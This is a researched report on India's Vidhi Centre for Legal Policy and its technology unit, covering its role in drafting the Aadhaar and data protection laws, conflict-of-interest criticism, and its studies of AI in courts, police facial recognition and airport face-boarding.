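# The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's research on AI and technology law

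## Vidhi, its technology unit and the people who have led it

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, or Vidhi, is a think tank in New Delhi that researches Indian law and helps governments write it. Since 2015 it has done a good deal of work on technology law, covering the national identity number, net neutrality, data protection and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A small unit called Applied Law and Technology Research (ALTR) now does much of this work. The ministries and regulators whose policies Vidhi studies are often also its clients, so it helps to know who runs and funds Vidhi before reading its research.

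### From unsolicited advice to drafting laws

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy traces its origin to a bill on liability for nuclear accidents that India's Parliament was considering in 2009 and 2010. A group of graduate students, including Arghya Sengupta, thought the bill needed work and sent the parliamentary standing committee an unsolicited report. Vidhi says the committee and the government accepted many of the suggestions. The project was first called the Pre-Legislative Briefing Service. *Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy*, a recruitment notice on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things, says it became a full-time institution in New Delhi in November 2013.

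Sengupta founded Vidhi with Debanshu Mukherjee, Dhvani Mehta and Alok Prasanna Kumar. All four hold the BCL, Oxford's postgraduate law degree. Mukherjee took on corporate law and financial regulation, Mehta took on health, and Kumar ran the work in Karnataka. Sengupta, who had been lecturing in administrative law at Oxford, became research director and still is. Vidhi is legally a not-for-profit company, so it may earn income but may not pay it out to its members. Donations to it qualify for tax relief.

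Vidhi publishes its own research, helps governments and public bodies turn policy into legal text, and occasionally goes to court. On its website, Vidhi lists two court cases, one on end-of-life medical directives and one against laws that discriminate against people with leprosy. It does much more drafting work, and says on the same page that it has helped with 37 statutes, 40 sets of rules and regulations, and 88 government projects.

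These tallies are hard to reconcile with other counts. Priyam Marik (2023), in a profile of Vidhi for *The Telegraph*, an Indian newspaper for which Sengupta writes a column, put the number of government engagements at 396. Sengupta (2026), in *Mr Arghya Sengupta CV*, gives "390+" assignments two and a half years later. The web page is undated and may be old, or "project" and "engagement" may mean different things. Counts for the leprosy campaign also differ. Vidhi's website refers to repealing 119 discriminatory laws, while Sengupta told Marik that the campaign had removed some 20 statutes over six years. A testimonial on the website from the Leprosy Mission Trust, Vidhi's partner in the campaign, suggests that 119 was the number of such laws the two organisations had identified. These discrepancies make Vidhi's counts of its own impact a poor basis for any argument about influence, though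 they don't mean that its drafting record is invented.

Sengupta's career shows how close Vidhi's drafting work brings it to the state. By his own account, he helped the telecom regulator write its 2016 rules against discriminatory data tariffs, which set net neutrality norms in India. He also helped draft the 2016 Act behind Aadhaar, the biometric identity number. He appeared in the Supreme Court for the telecom regulator and the State of Haryana in the case over whether Indians have a fundamental right to privacy. After the court held that they do, he sat on the expert committee that drafted a data protection law. He has also served on a Supreme Court sub-committee on the third phase of the e-Courts project, which digitises the courts, and on a government committee on the rules for DigiLocker, the state's online document wallet. In 2025 he returned to nuclear law, helping the Department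 of Atomic Energy draft the SHANTI Act, a single legal framework for the nuclear power sector.

### Who asks for the work

Two public bodies matter most for Vidhi's work on AI. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) leads on data protection and AI policy and drafts the rules in both. NITI Aayog, which replaced the Planning Commission in 2015, is the central government's policy think tank. It cannot make law, but it published a series of papers on "Responsible AI".

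An outside organisation can advise such bodies through consultations or commissioned studies. In a consultation, a ministry publishes a draft or discussion paper, invites written comments from anyone by a deadline, and decides what to adopt. Under a 2014 government policy, draft laws should be open for comment for at least 30 days, but no statute enforces this. In a commissioned study, the ministry or regulator picks an outside organisation to research a question or prepare a text, often for a fee, and controls what happens to the result. The commissioned organisation has a say much earlier than those who respond to a consultation, usually before the public has seen anything.

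Jyotsana Singh, a former research fellow in technology and fintech, worked mainly on projects from ministries, departments and regulators, and advised at various stages of law-making, according to Vidhi's profile of her.

### Money and independence

Vidhi's funding comes from grants and government work. Marik reports that it takes no commissions from the private sector. Sengupta told him that the founders decided at the start to refuse foreign funding so that Indians themselves would pay for better Indian laws.

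Companies can still donate to Vidhi. Its 2025–26 impact report groups patrons into foundations, corporate social responsibility donors and individuals. The foundations include Tata Trusts, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, Azim Premji Philanthropic Initiatives and the Pirojsha Godrej Foundation. The corporate donors include APAR Industries and Godrej Seeds and Genetics. The individuals include K. K. Venugopal, a former Attorney General of India, and Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer.

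The list gives no amounts and does not match donors to teams. Vidhi credits Azim Premji Philanthropic Initiatives with supporting a specific programme, the Samvidhaan Fellowship on constitutional law. The list does not link any patron to ALTR, so it is not evidence that Tata Trusts or Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, for example, fund Vidhi's AI research. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies, a general funder, says it gives its support partly because Vidhi offers "a channel for direct impact into policy making".

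On its website, Vidhi lists its values as non-partisan engagement, research excellence and independence. Marik, in an otherwise admiring profile, notes that people have often seen Vidhi as a "handmaiden" of the central government, though Sengupta thought that view had faded by 2023. He defends Vidhi by saying that it will work with any government, whatever its party, and that it only makes suggestions, which then have to get past civil servants, committees, ministers, the Cabinet and Parliament.

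That is a fair answer to the charge that Vidhi secretly writes India's laws, but a weaker one to concerns about its incentives. An organisation that wants more commissions from a ministry has a reason to go easy on it, no matter how many officials later revise the draft. Refusing corporate commissions does not reduce that incentive, and may make Vidhi's budget depend more on government work. How much more depends on the split between grants and government fees, which neither the patron list nor Marik's profile gives.

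Bahram Vakil, a corporate lawyer who recently joined Vidhi's board, takes the opposite view. In an interview for the impact report, he called Vidhi "a kind of go-to for the government" and credited the quality of its work and its neutrality. As a board member he has an interest in praising Vidhi, but his explanation is plausible because a ministry that wants a draft to survive a court challenge gains little from flattery.

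### What ALTR is for

Vidhi describes ALTR as an interdisciplinary initiative to use technology for the public good in the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. It lists the initiative's subjects as free speech, privacy, competition, labour rights and the regulation of communications technology. Its reasoning is that internet rules have to fit both the internet's particular features and the conditions of countries where many people still lack access to technology and basic rights remain an aspiration. On this view, a country like India should be wary of copying European or American rules wholesale.

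That statement does not mention AI, but LatestLaws' *Job Post* (2023), a January advertisement for a research fellow, divides Vidhi's technology work into general IT governance, data governance, and the ethics and governance of AI "with an India-centric approach".

Vidhi's description of the unit gives no founding date. The 2023 advertisement does not name ALTR, but it uses nearly the same phrase about technology for the public good, so the programme was running by then. Vidhi's technology work is certainly older than that, and lawyers on other teams have done some of it. Lalit Panda, for example, who helped draft the first version of the data protection law, joined what was then the Public Law team and now works on regulatory design.

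Vidhi uses three names for its technology unit, all shortened to ALTR. Staff pages use both "Applied Law and Technology Research" and "Centre for Applied Law and Technology Research", and the 2025–26 impact report uses "Centre for Applied Law and Technology and Regulation".

### Gaur, Jauhar and Ahmed

Three people have led the unit, each with a different background. Vidhi has not published the date of either handover.

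Akriti Gaur, who came first, graduated in law from the National Law University, Jodhpur, in 2015. In 2017, she and Sengupta published an article on how India makes treaties. According to Vidhi's profile of Gaur, she advised central ministries and the governments of Delhi and Karnataka, and worked on privacy, the digital economy, online platforms and cybersecurity. She has since worked at Yale Law School and the European Court of Human Rights. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Akriti Gaur* lists her at the center, which is Harvard's institute for the study of the internet. She is studying what happens to democratic debate when people start using AI agents (software that acts on a user's behalf) in their political lives.

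Ameen Jauhar moved the unit's work closer to AI and the courts. Before joining Vidhi, he took a law degree and then a master's at University College London on the use of evidence in policy. According to Vidhi's profile of him, he focuses on AI ethics and governance, and on data trusts, in which a trustee manages data on other people's behalf. He also worked with the Supreme Court's committees on AI and e-Courts for JALDI, Vidhi's programme on court delays. Jai Vipra, a colleague at ALTR, studied the economics of platforms.

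Jauhar had probably left Vidhi by April 2025, since the impact report's list of everyone who worked there in the following twelve months omits him. The Centre for Responsible AI's *Ameen Jauhar* now lists him as an associate research fellow at the centre, which is part of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, and as data governance lead at CABI, an international agricultural research organisation. At the centre he co-wrote two 2024 papers on involving affected people in decisions about AI. A second profile, IIT Madras' *Ameen Jauhar*, also gives him the title "Senior Resident Fellow", his rank at Vidhi, so he may have worked at Vidhi and the centre at the same time.

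Shehnaz Ahmed, the current lead, is a financial regulation lawyer. She came from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas and worked at Vidhi on digital payments and financial regulation. An author's note beneath Ahmed (2023), a December opinion piece for the *Financial Express*, calls her "Lead, Fintech and ALTR", but Vidhi updates such notes after publication, so it doesn't show when she was appointed. The impact report is firmer evidence and lists her as lead for the year to March 2026. Vidhi's *Shehnaz Ahmed* still lists her as lead, working with ministries and regulators on data protection, AI, fintech and digital public infrastructure, the Indian term for shared state-backed systems such as digital identity and payments.

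The change of lead from Jauhar to Ahmed seems significant for the unit's work. Regulators constantly need rules written on payments and data protection, and a lead who knows financial regulation is well placed to get that work. There is no record of whether Vidhi chose her for that reason.

### The 2025–26 team

The impact report lists eight people in the unit. Their names and roles are in separate columns but in the same order, and staff pages confirm five of the eight pairings.

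| Name | Role in 2025–26 | Basis for the role |
|---|---|---|
| Shehnaz Ahmed | Lead | Impact report and staff page |
| Kahaan Mehta | Senior Resident Fellow | Impact report and staff page |
| Karishma Shrivastava | Senior Resident Fellow | Column order in the impact report |
| Nirmalya Chaudhuri | Research Fellow | Column order in the impact report |
| Pinki Chaudhuri | Consultant | Column order in the impact report |
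| Rudraksh Lakra | Research Fellow | Impact report and staff page |
| Supriya Shekhar | Research Fellow | Impact report and staff page |
| Vrinda Pareek | Senior Resident Fellow | Impact report and staff page |

Pareek's work is the closest to AI law-making. According to her Vidhi profile, *Vrinda Pareek*, she drafts legislation and policy with central and state departments on AI, data governance, digital public services and fintech. Before joining Vidhi, she assisted the amicus curiae (a lawyer who advises the court without representing either side) in India's first copyright case about AI models.

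Kahaan Mehta's background is closer to civil liberties. Mehta's Vidhi staff page lists work on internet shutdowns, online speech, privacy and AI governance, including a spell at the Software Freedom Law Center, a digital rights group. Supriya Shekhar works on competition law, AI and data protection, and her staff page mentions a Meta fellowship for research on privacy and antitrust. The fellowship was a personal award, so it does not breach Vidhi's rule on private commissions, but a reader of her work on platforms would want to know about it. Lakra came from the research group IT for Change and the law firm Ikigai Law. Nirmalya Chaudhuri's staff page lists his interests as privacy and data protection. The staff pages of Mehta, Lakra and Chaudhuri all feature *In Their Best Interests*, a review of Indian law on children's safety online.

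The eight names cover everyone employed at any point between April 2025 and March 2026, and the team has changed since. Vidhi's page on Rudraksh Lakra now describes him in the past tense. Its alumni page lists Chaudhuri and Pareek, although Pareek's own page still lists her as staff. Such turnover is unsurprising if the terms in the 2023 advertisement are typical, since it was for a one-year post, renewable on performance, for someone with at most three years' experience.

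## Data protection and digital identity law, from 2015

Vidhi's technology work began in 2015 with two public bodies, the telecom regulator and the authority that issues Aadhaar numbers. Its technology unit came later and grew out of a third, larger project, the drafting of a data protection law.

### Net neutrality and Aadhaar

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all content alike. In December 2015 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India asked the public whether providers should be allowed to charge different prices for data depending on the website or app. Facebook's Free Basics, which offered a small set of websites without data charges, was the best-known scheme of this kind.

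Two months later the regulator banned the practice. The new regulations prohibit providers from charging discriminatory tariffs based on content, or signing contracts to get round the ban (TRAI, 2016). Providers may still cut prices for emergency services or during a public emergency. The regulator preferred a flat ban to judging each tariff separately, because a ban gives companies certainty and investigations are slow and expensive.

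Vidhi helped with the research and drafting. Agarwal and Rautray (2018), in *From net neutrality to IBC & Aadhaar*, a profile for the *Economic Times*, write that its intervention led to the end of Free Basics. That seems too generous. The regulator said it had received an "overwhelming number" of detailed responses, and it's hard to separate the effect of Vidhi's research from that of everything else the regulator had to consider.

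The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) was already issuing Aadhaar numbers under an executive order when Vidhi became involved. The 2016 Act gave the authority and the numbers a basis in statute. Its main purpose is to get subsidies and benefits to the right people. According to Vidhi's page *The Aadhaar (Targeted Delivery of Financial and Other Subsidies, Benefits and Services) Act, 2016*, Vidhi helped UIDAI draft the Act and build privacy protections into it. Under the Act, UIDAI may not record religion, caste, tribe or ethnicity. Anyone who wants to check a person's identity against the database needs that person's consent, and nobody may share fingerprints or iris scans for any reason. Other information, such as names and addresses, may be shared for national security, subject to procedural safeguards.

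The Act left the details to regulations, which Vidhi also helped with. Vidhi's *Regulations Under the Aadhaar Act* (2016) lists enrolment, authentication, data security and information sharing among the subjects they covered. In March 2018 a minister told Parliament that the government had paid Vidhi about Rs 4.8 million over five years for legal work on Aadhaar. The figure appears in The Caravan's *From Aadhaar to Aarogya Setu, Vidhi's questionable role in technology-related policy making* (2020), the most detailed criticism of Vidhi's technology work.

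Sengupta told Agarwal and Rautray that most opposition to Aadhaar was to the concept, which Vidhi did not invent, so he did not take it as criticism of Vidhi's work. This is a reasonable answer to people who object to biometric identity numbers as such, but it doesn't address objections to the national security exception, a clause of the kind Vidhi was there to advise on.

### The privacy case and the Srikrishna committee

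Opponents had been challenging Aadhaar in the Supreme Court since 2012, arguing that it violated privacy. India's Constitution does not mention privacy, so the court first had to decide whether Indians had a right to it. Nine judges took up that question in 2017.

Sengupta, appearing for the State of Haryana and the telecom regulator, argued that there was no separate fundamental right to privacy. He said that the right to liberty already covered whatever needed protecting, called a right to privacy "conceptually unsound", and said that only a data protection statute could deal with the problem. On 24 August 2017 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that privacy is part of the right to life and personal liberty under Article 21 of the Constitution and extends to personal data. The state may infringe it only under a law, for a public purpose, and in a way that is necessary and proportionate.

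The government had already appointed a committee to draft a data protection law. MeitY's *Constitution of a Committee of Experts* (2017), the official memorandum, is dated 31 July, more than three weeks before the judgment, although National Law Review presents the committee as a result of the judgment. B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, chaired the committee. Sengupta was one of its ten members, and five of the others were serving officials, including the chief executive of UIDAI. Rethink Aadhaar, a campaign against the scheme, objected to how the government had put the committee together. Its demands, reported in Governance Now's *Have diverse representation in data protection panel*, included the minutes of all meetings and a draft bill that it said MeitY had already written.

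Vidhi also worked for the committee as an organisation. MeitY later told Parliament that it had engaged Vidhi for "man power support" at a rate of Rs 880,000. Vidhi's *A Fourth Way* describes a bigger role. By this account, Vidhi published its own data protection report, with support from the Centre for Digital Financial Inclusion, and MeitY then engaged Vidhi to help the committee draft its report and bill. Sengupta was therefore helping to decide on text that his own staff had helped to write. Vidhi says it used the expertise from this project to set up ALTR.

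### What the 2018 draft contained

The committee delivered its report, *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, and a draft bill on 27 July 2018. The report's central idea came from the law of trusts, where a fiduciary must act in another person's interest because that person has little choice but to trust them. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*, the committee saw the relationship between a person and a company holding their data as fiduciary. The draft bill therefore called the person a "data principal" and the organisation a "data fiduciary".

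The mechanisms are set out in PRS Legislative Research's *The Personal Data Protection (Draft) Bill, 2018*, a briefing by a Delhi group that analyses bills for legislators:

- **Consent.** An organisation normally needed consent to process personal data, and explicit consent for sensitive data such as biometrics, finances, caste or religious belief. It could do without consent in a medical emergency, for example, or for some employment purposes.
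- **Duties and rights.** An organisation had to explain what it was collecting and why, collect no more than it needed, and keep it no longer than necessary. People could correct their data, move it to another provider, and restrict its continued disclosure (the "right to be forgotten").
- **A regulator.** A Data Protection Authority with a chairperson and six members would write detailed regulations, investigate and impose penalties. Failing to report a harmful breach promptly could cost up to Rs 50 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.
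- **Local storage.** Organisations had to keep a copy of personal data on a server in India.

The state had to follow these rules too, with two large exceptions. It did not need consent to provide a service or benefit, or to issue a licence or permit. When it processed data for national security under a law, it only had to do so fairly and keep the data secure.

The committee had a decent argument for dropping consent in welfare schemes. Someone who needs a ration card can't really refuse the state's terms, so their consent means little. Its report therefore recommended limiting the exception to bodies directly providing welfare or carrying out regulation, but the draft bill applied it to every state service. PRS Legislative Research pointed out that a state-owned bank could then process customers' data without consent, while a private bank could not. Vidhi specialised in drafting, but this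 looks like a drafting failure, since the committee's report had warned that an exception for all public functions might be too wide.

The committee was stricter on national security. It said any exemption must be necessary, proportionate and "pursuant to a law that meets the test of constitutionality", according to Firstpost's *Draft data protection law exempts security of state and journalistic activities*. India's intelligence agencies had no such law. The committee called this "potentially unconstitutional" and wanted Parliament to pass one.

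### The "fourth way"

The committee described its approach as a "fourth path", after those of the United States, the European Union and China, though Vidhi prefers the term "fourth way". In the usual account, given in Swarajya's *How India is aiming to balance digital economy ambitions*, the United States leaves data largely to the market, China treats it as a matter of national security, and the European Union puts individual rights first. Vidhi says the draft did not force a choice between rights and prosperity. In its view, India needed a law that protected people without making it too hard to use data for their benefit, and other countries in the Global South could learn from it.

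National Law Review observed that much of the draft resembled the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The consent rules, individual rights and turnover-based fines were all similar. The clearest difference was the local storage requirement, which EU law does not have. The fiduciary idea was also distinctive, but the draft did little to define the duty. Organisations had to process data in a "fair and reasonable" way, and the committee left courts and regulators to work out what that meant.

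The fourth way mostly used European mechanisms, but justified them differently and gave the state more latitude. The Internet Democracy Project, an Indian digital rights group, expressed its doubts in the title of its submission to MeitY, *Is the fourth way going far enough?* Vidhi calls the committee's report a "Magna Carta" for data protection in the Global South and says the draft has informed debates in other countries, but does not name any.

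### State exemptions after 2018

Passing a law took five more years. The government introduced a revised bill in December 2019, a joint parliamentary committee reported on it two years later, and the government withdrew it in August 2022. A new, shorter draft followed that November, and Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023.

The 2023 bill kept the terms "principal" and "fiduciary", along with consent, notice and the duty to report breaches, but dropped or changed much else. The comparison below draws on the 2018 briefing and on PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, which covers the bill as the government introduced it.

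| | 2018 draft | 2023 bill |
|---|---|---|
| National security exemption | Only under a law | By government notification |
| Duties left after that exemption | Fair processing and data security | Possibly none |
| State services and benefits | No consent needed | No consent needed, and the state may reuse the data for other services |
| Regulator | Authority that writes regulations and enforces them | Board that decides cases, with two-year renewable terms |
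| Moving data to another provider; right to be forgotten | Included | Dropped |
| Data storage | Copy kept in India | Transfer abroad allowed, except to restricted countries |

The change in the first row matters most. It affects, for example, the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), a government system that links bank, credit card, visa and travel databases for intelligence agencies. Under the 2018 draft, NATGRID could not have claimed the security exemption until Parliament passed a law authorising what it does. Under the 2023 text, the central government can exempt it by notification. The 2018 exemption was also wide, but the committee expected a separate law to limit what agencies could collect and how long they could keep it. PRS Legislative Research notes that India still has no such law.

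This shift began with the 2019 bill. Its clause 35 let the government exempt any of its agencies when it thought this necessary for security or public order. Srikrishna called the change dangerous and said somebody should challenge it in the Supreme Court. Sengupta defended the bill, telling the *Hindustan Times* that it was "largely in keeping with the structure" his committee had proposed. He was right that the structure had survived, but clause 35 could undo much of it, and his defence did not address that clause.

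Vidhi's other published comments on the bills were also favourable. *A free & fair digital economy* (Sengupta, 2018), published three days after the committee reported, presented the draft as an assertion of Indian sovereignty that also protected citizens. An article on Vidhi's technology page calls the Personal Data Protection Bill "progressive" for reducing the imbalance of information between users and large technology companies. The bill's treatment of companies was the strongest part of the case for it.

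MeitY notified the rules under the Act in November 2025. They cover notice, breach reporting, retention periods and how the Data Protection Board works, as the law firm Nishith Desai Associates explained in *2025* (2026), its review of the year. The provisions on the Board took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, who handle permissions on people's behalf, were due to take effect a year later, and most of the rest in May 2027. The rules cannot remove the government's power to exempt its agencies, because that power comes from the Act.

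### The conflict-of-interest charge

The Caravan, an Indian long-form magazine, argued in August 2020 that Vidhi had advised on privacy law while serving clients with an interest in weakening it. Its strongest evidence concerns mid-2017. In April and May, Sengupta was in the Supreme Court defending the requirement to link Aadhaar to tax records. On 19 May, Vidhi gave the minister in charge of MeitY a presentation proposing a data protection law and an expert committee that Vidhi would set up. In June, MeitY proposed its own committee, which included Sengupta.

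Vidhi called the allegations "baseless". It said that the court had decided the tax case on 9 June, seven weeks before the government formed the committee, and that the committee's work went far beyond Aadhaar. Both statements are true, but neither addresses the May presentation or the privacy case, which was still undecided when Sengupta joined the committee.

Sengupta's two roles were at least consistent in substance. He told the court that India needed a data protection statute instead of a new constitutional right, then helped draft such a statute. A lawyer's argument for a client is also a poor guide to his own views. The harder problem is that Vidhi proposed the law and the committee, then received a seat on the committee and a contract. Sanjay Hegde, a senior Supreme Court advocate, told Agarwal and Rautray that he saw "credibility issues" in Sengupta arguing for Aadhaar while helping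 draft the law that would govern it.

The Caravan also found unannounced work for the Ministry of Home Affairs, which oversees domestic intelligence. According to Vidhi's company filings, the ministry owed it Rs 2.1 million for 2017–18 and NATGRID owed it Rs 90,000 for 2018–19. The filings did not describe the work. Two former employees said they had heard that NATGRID had approached Vidhi about a project. One of them said NATGRID apparently wanted to know whether it needed a law to operate after the privacy judgment. If so, the committee's public report gave an answer unwelcome to NATGRID, which it listed among the bodies operating without a legal framework. That counts against the idea that the fees bought leniency, but it doesn't excuse the secrecy, particularly as the same employees said Vidhi had not told all its staff about the project.

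Other parts of the article are weaker. It lists donors with interests in the digital economy, notably Rohini Nilekani, whose husband Nandan was the chief architect of Aadhaar, but it does not show that any donor influenced a draft. It also quotes Alok Prasanna Kumar, one of Vidhi's founders, saying after the privacy judgment that the government would have to justify its demands for biometric data. His remark reads more naturally as a description of the burden the court had just placed on the state than as advice to find legal cover for Aadhaar, which is how the magazine interprets it.

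The article's broader complaint is that India builds digital systems before it writes the laws to govern them. An unnamed privacy activist argued that private volunteers build a system with special access to government, and that Vidhi then helps write law to fit the software. The example was Aarogya Setu, the contact-tracing app that the government launched in April 2020, before India had a data protection law. Sengupta contributed to the app's legal framework, and the government did not publish the list of contributors until late May. Aadhaar numbers were likewise issued years before the Aadhaar Act was passed, though in both cases it was the government that chose to build first.

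Sengupta had answered the question about donors two years earlier, when he told Agarwal and Rautray that any funding creates a conflict and "my answer to that is transparency". Their profile offers some support for Vidhi's independence. An unnamed senior official told them that Vidhi often refused to include the government's suggestions when it thought a court would reject them. But a Union minister, also unnamed, said that hiring Vidhi was "about comfort as well as secrecy".

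## AI in courts, policing and airports, 2019 to 2024

ALTR's first large AI projects dealt with the Indian state's existing use of AI to run courts, identify suspects and board airline passengers. Vidhi formally set up the ALTR team in September 2020, while a parliamentary committee was still examining the data protection bill. NITI Aayog paid for the team's study of airports, but nobody commissioned its study of the police.

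### A strategy for the courts

By 2021 the Supreme Court had an AI committee and was piloting two tools, SUVAS for translation and SUPACE for court administration. In April 2021 Vidhi published *Responsible AI for the Indian Justice System*, a strategy paper written with the Kolkata research institute TCG CREST. It proposed what the courts should do next and in what order.

Some of the possible uses the paper describes are administrative, such as scheduling hearings, drawing up cause lists (the daily lists of cases), sorting cases by priority and helping review documentary evidence. Others come closer to judging, such as legal research, or faster handling of traffic fines and compensation claims after road accidents. The paper asks for openly accessible judicial datasets, which all of these uses need.

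Under the roadmap, the courts would first adopt a governing charter, consult lawyers and others affected, and plan training. They would also expand the Supreme Court's AI committee and draw on private developers. Next, they would run administrative pilots, and they would introduce tools that assist decisions only after learning from those pilots.

That order is sensible, but administration and judging are less separate than the roadmap implies. Software that ranks cases by urgency affects how long a prisoner waits for a bail hearing, even though a judge still decides whether to grant bail.

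The paper identifies opaque software, biased data and judges who defer to a machine as immediate risks. The longer-term risk it describes is "value lock-in", in which the law could stagnate if AI tools made it resistant to revision. It also warns that heavy use of AI could change the judiciary's role as a check on the government and Parliament. The paper ends with a draft charter, which Vidhi called a conversation starter. The charter contains principles on improving the delivery of justice, protecting individual rights and leaving room for the technology to develop.

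The Supreme Court produced draft rules on AI in courts in June 2026, five years later. Vidhi had wanted a charter from the start, but by 2021 the court was already piloting tools without one. Vidhi's charter was not binding, whereas court rules are meant to be followed. This sequence does not show that the court drew on Vidhi's text, and the ideas had other sources, such as the ethical charter for AI in judicial systems that a European justice commission published in 2018.

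### Who would bear the errors in Delhi

Indian police forces were adopting facial recognition at the same time, with much less public discussion. In 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau, a central government agency, invited bids for a nationwide system. Delhi Police had software for finding missing children, and reportedly used it to identify people protesting against that year's citizenship law. ALTR responded with three working papers in 2021.

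Jai Vipra wrote the second of them, Vidhi's *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi*. The study did not count wrongful matches or arrests. It used the location of police stations to infer who would suffer most from them:

1. Vipra laid ward population figures over a map of police station areas, to estimate how many people each station served.
2. She treated a small population per station as a sign of heavy policing, and took the lowest fifth of areas. There were 34, each with fewer than 46,000 people.
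3. She set aside 14 of these, such as Parliament Street and Connaught Place, because few civilians live there or because they house important government or diplomatic buildings. That left 20.
4. In nearly half of the 20, she estimated that Muslims made up more than 12.86% of residents, which is their share of Delhi's population.
5. Facial recognition sometimes picks out the wrong person, so heavily policed people should suffer more of its mistakes. Earlier research had also found police bias against Muslims. Vipra concluded that the technology would probably harm Muslims disproportionately.

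The fourth step is the weakest. "Nearly half" is hard to interpret without knowing how many of Delhi's other police areas also exceed 12.86%, which Vidhi's summary doesn't include. An area at 13% counts the same as one at 60%. The number of stations is also only a rough guide to policing, because some stations may have more officers than others.

Jauhar and Vipra (2022) acknowledged other limits in *The increasing footprint of facial recognition technology in Indian law enforcement*. The data did not show that anyone had deliberately over-policed Muslim areas, or that all Muslim areas were over-policed. Vipra had also tried to map CCTV cameras, but the police supplied incomplete records, which showed only that the cameras were unevenly spread.

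The study therefore supports a fairly tentative prediction of unequal harm. Bar & Bench's *Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy releases paper on Facial Recognition Technology*, a legal news report, overstated this by saying the study looked at how police use "ended up discriminating" against some groups. The study had not measured discrimination. Vidhi's own summary also overstates the finding when it says the effect on Muslims is "almost inevitably" disproportionate.

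Vipra recommended that Delhi Police stop using the technology until the public and its representatives had examined the questions of equality and over-policing. This recommendation doesn't depend entirely on the map. In *Explained*, an article for *The Hindu*, Tripathi and Jain reported that Delhi Police treats any match above 80% similarity as positive. A similarity score is not the probability that the match is right, and a lower cut-off lets through more wrong matches.

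Later reporting strengthened the call for a halt. The Wire and the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025) found that police had arrested people solely on the basis of facial recognition, without solid corroborating evidence or credible witnesses. This problem differs from the one Vipra mapped because it can affect people in any part of the city.

### Private suppliers

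For the third paper, *Procurement of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India* (2021), Jauhar and Vipra tried to find out which companies supplied the police and on what terms. They filed requests under India's Right to Information Act with four police authorities. Tamil Nadu, Punjab and Telangana gave no substantive reply.

The police in Surat, Gujarat, did reply, and denied having any agreement with the Japanese company NEC. But NEC said on its website that it had supplied them with facial recognition, and quoted the city's police commissioner. Either the police had used the system without a contract or one of the accounts was wrong. Jauhar and Vipra lacked the time and money to appeal against any of the responses, so they never established which was true.

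Jauhar and Vipra fell back on news reports and company websites, which named the Indian start-ups Staqu, Innefu Labs and FaceTagr as suppliers, along with NEC and the Israeli company Cortica. In Chennai, police could photograph someone in the street and search for the face in a FaceTagr database, which reportedly covered 12,000 offenders in 2017. One newspaper reported that officers used it on a group of people who were quarrelling and found that one had cases pending. Jauhar and Vipra doubted that such a search could be necessary or proportionate.

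The paper's best argument is that secrecy about the software can give its supplier something close to immunity, regardless of the law. A person the software misidentifies might sue the developer for a faulty product or the state for relying on it. Either claim needs evidence of what the police bought, how accurate it was and who had agreed to bear the risk.

Its argument about profit has less evidence behind it. Jauhar and Vipra thought that suppliers backed by venture capital could sell cheaply to win police customers, which would encourage more surveillance than the public would choose. Their detailed evidence came from Clearview AI, an American company that offered police free trials, and they compared the situation to private prisons in the United States. They had little Indian evidence because of the secrecy they were criticising, and only presumed that Indian suppliers could offer similar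 discounts.

They recommended that the police publish every agreement, with details of the databases used, accuracy, price and each party's liability. They also wanted liability rules for developers and possibly for the state agencies using their products, judicial oversight of surveillance, and a law on facial recognition.

### Legal authority

In the first paper in the series, *Indian Law Enforcement's Ongoing Usage of Automated Facial Recognition Tech*, Jauhar (2021) found no statute that authorised police use of facial recognition or set limits on it. When challenged over the national system, the National Crime Records Bureau had cited a 2009 cabinet note. Jauhar argued that a note could not replace legislation. He also presumed that the note contained no accountability measures, but admitted that parts of his argument were speculative because so little was public.

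Without a statute, police use could fail the test in the 2017 privacy judgment before a court considers whether it is proportionate. Jauhar added that the "sweeping exemptions" in the 2019 data protection bill would probably prevent any meaningful regulation of the police. Sengupta had defended that bill, so Vidhi's staff took different public positions on it.

Jauhar also argued that the Indian Evidence Act of 1872, which a new law replaced in 2024, did not cover facial recognition matches. The Act let courts admit electronic records such as emails and phone recordings, but a match is a prediction by software. This is a good reason not to treat a match as proof of guilt. It is a weaker reason to stop police from using one as a lead, because they can look for other evidence once they have a name.

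He left open whether India should ban the technology, suspend it or regulate it. The Telangana High Court has since asked the state government to respond to a petition against police using it without a valid law. In *Addressing Constitutional Challenges in Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, Jauhar and Vipra (2022) urged the state to take the opportunity to legislate. Vidhi (2022) also raised the issue of arbitrary police use in a submission to the UN human rights office.

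### From police cameras to airport gates

This criticism of one part of the state helped Vidhi win work from another, NITI Aayog. In Vidhi's *Leveraging Responsible Tech*, Anna Roy, a senior adviser at NITI Aayog, called the centre's independent work on unregulated facial recognition "insightful" and gave it as one reason for commissioning a study of Digi Yatra.

Digi Yatra is a voluntary scheme that lets passengers pass through Indian airports by showing their faces instead of documents. Passengers enrol in an app that stores a digital travel credential on their phone, and cameras check their identity at points in the airport. People who don't enrol show their documents to staff as before.

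NITI Aayog published Vidhi's study as a discussion paper in November 2022 and as a research paper, NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), in April 2024. It rests on a distinction between two kinds of matching:

- **1:1 matching, or verification,** compares a live face with one stored image, to check that people are who they say they are. Unlocking a phone works this way.
- **1:n matching, or identification,** compares a face with many stored images, to find out who someone is. Police use it to look for suspects, often without the person knowing.

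Searching many images multiplies the chances of a mistake. Suppose software wrongly matches people once in 10,000 comparisons. A 1:1 check would accept one in 10,000 impostors, while a search of 12,000 faces, the reported size of Chennai's database, would produce 1.2 wrong matches on average. Police photographs are also often poorer than those taken at enrolment. A passenger whom the gate rejects can go to a manual check, but a wrongly matched suspect may go to jail.

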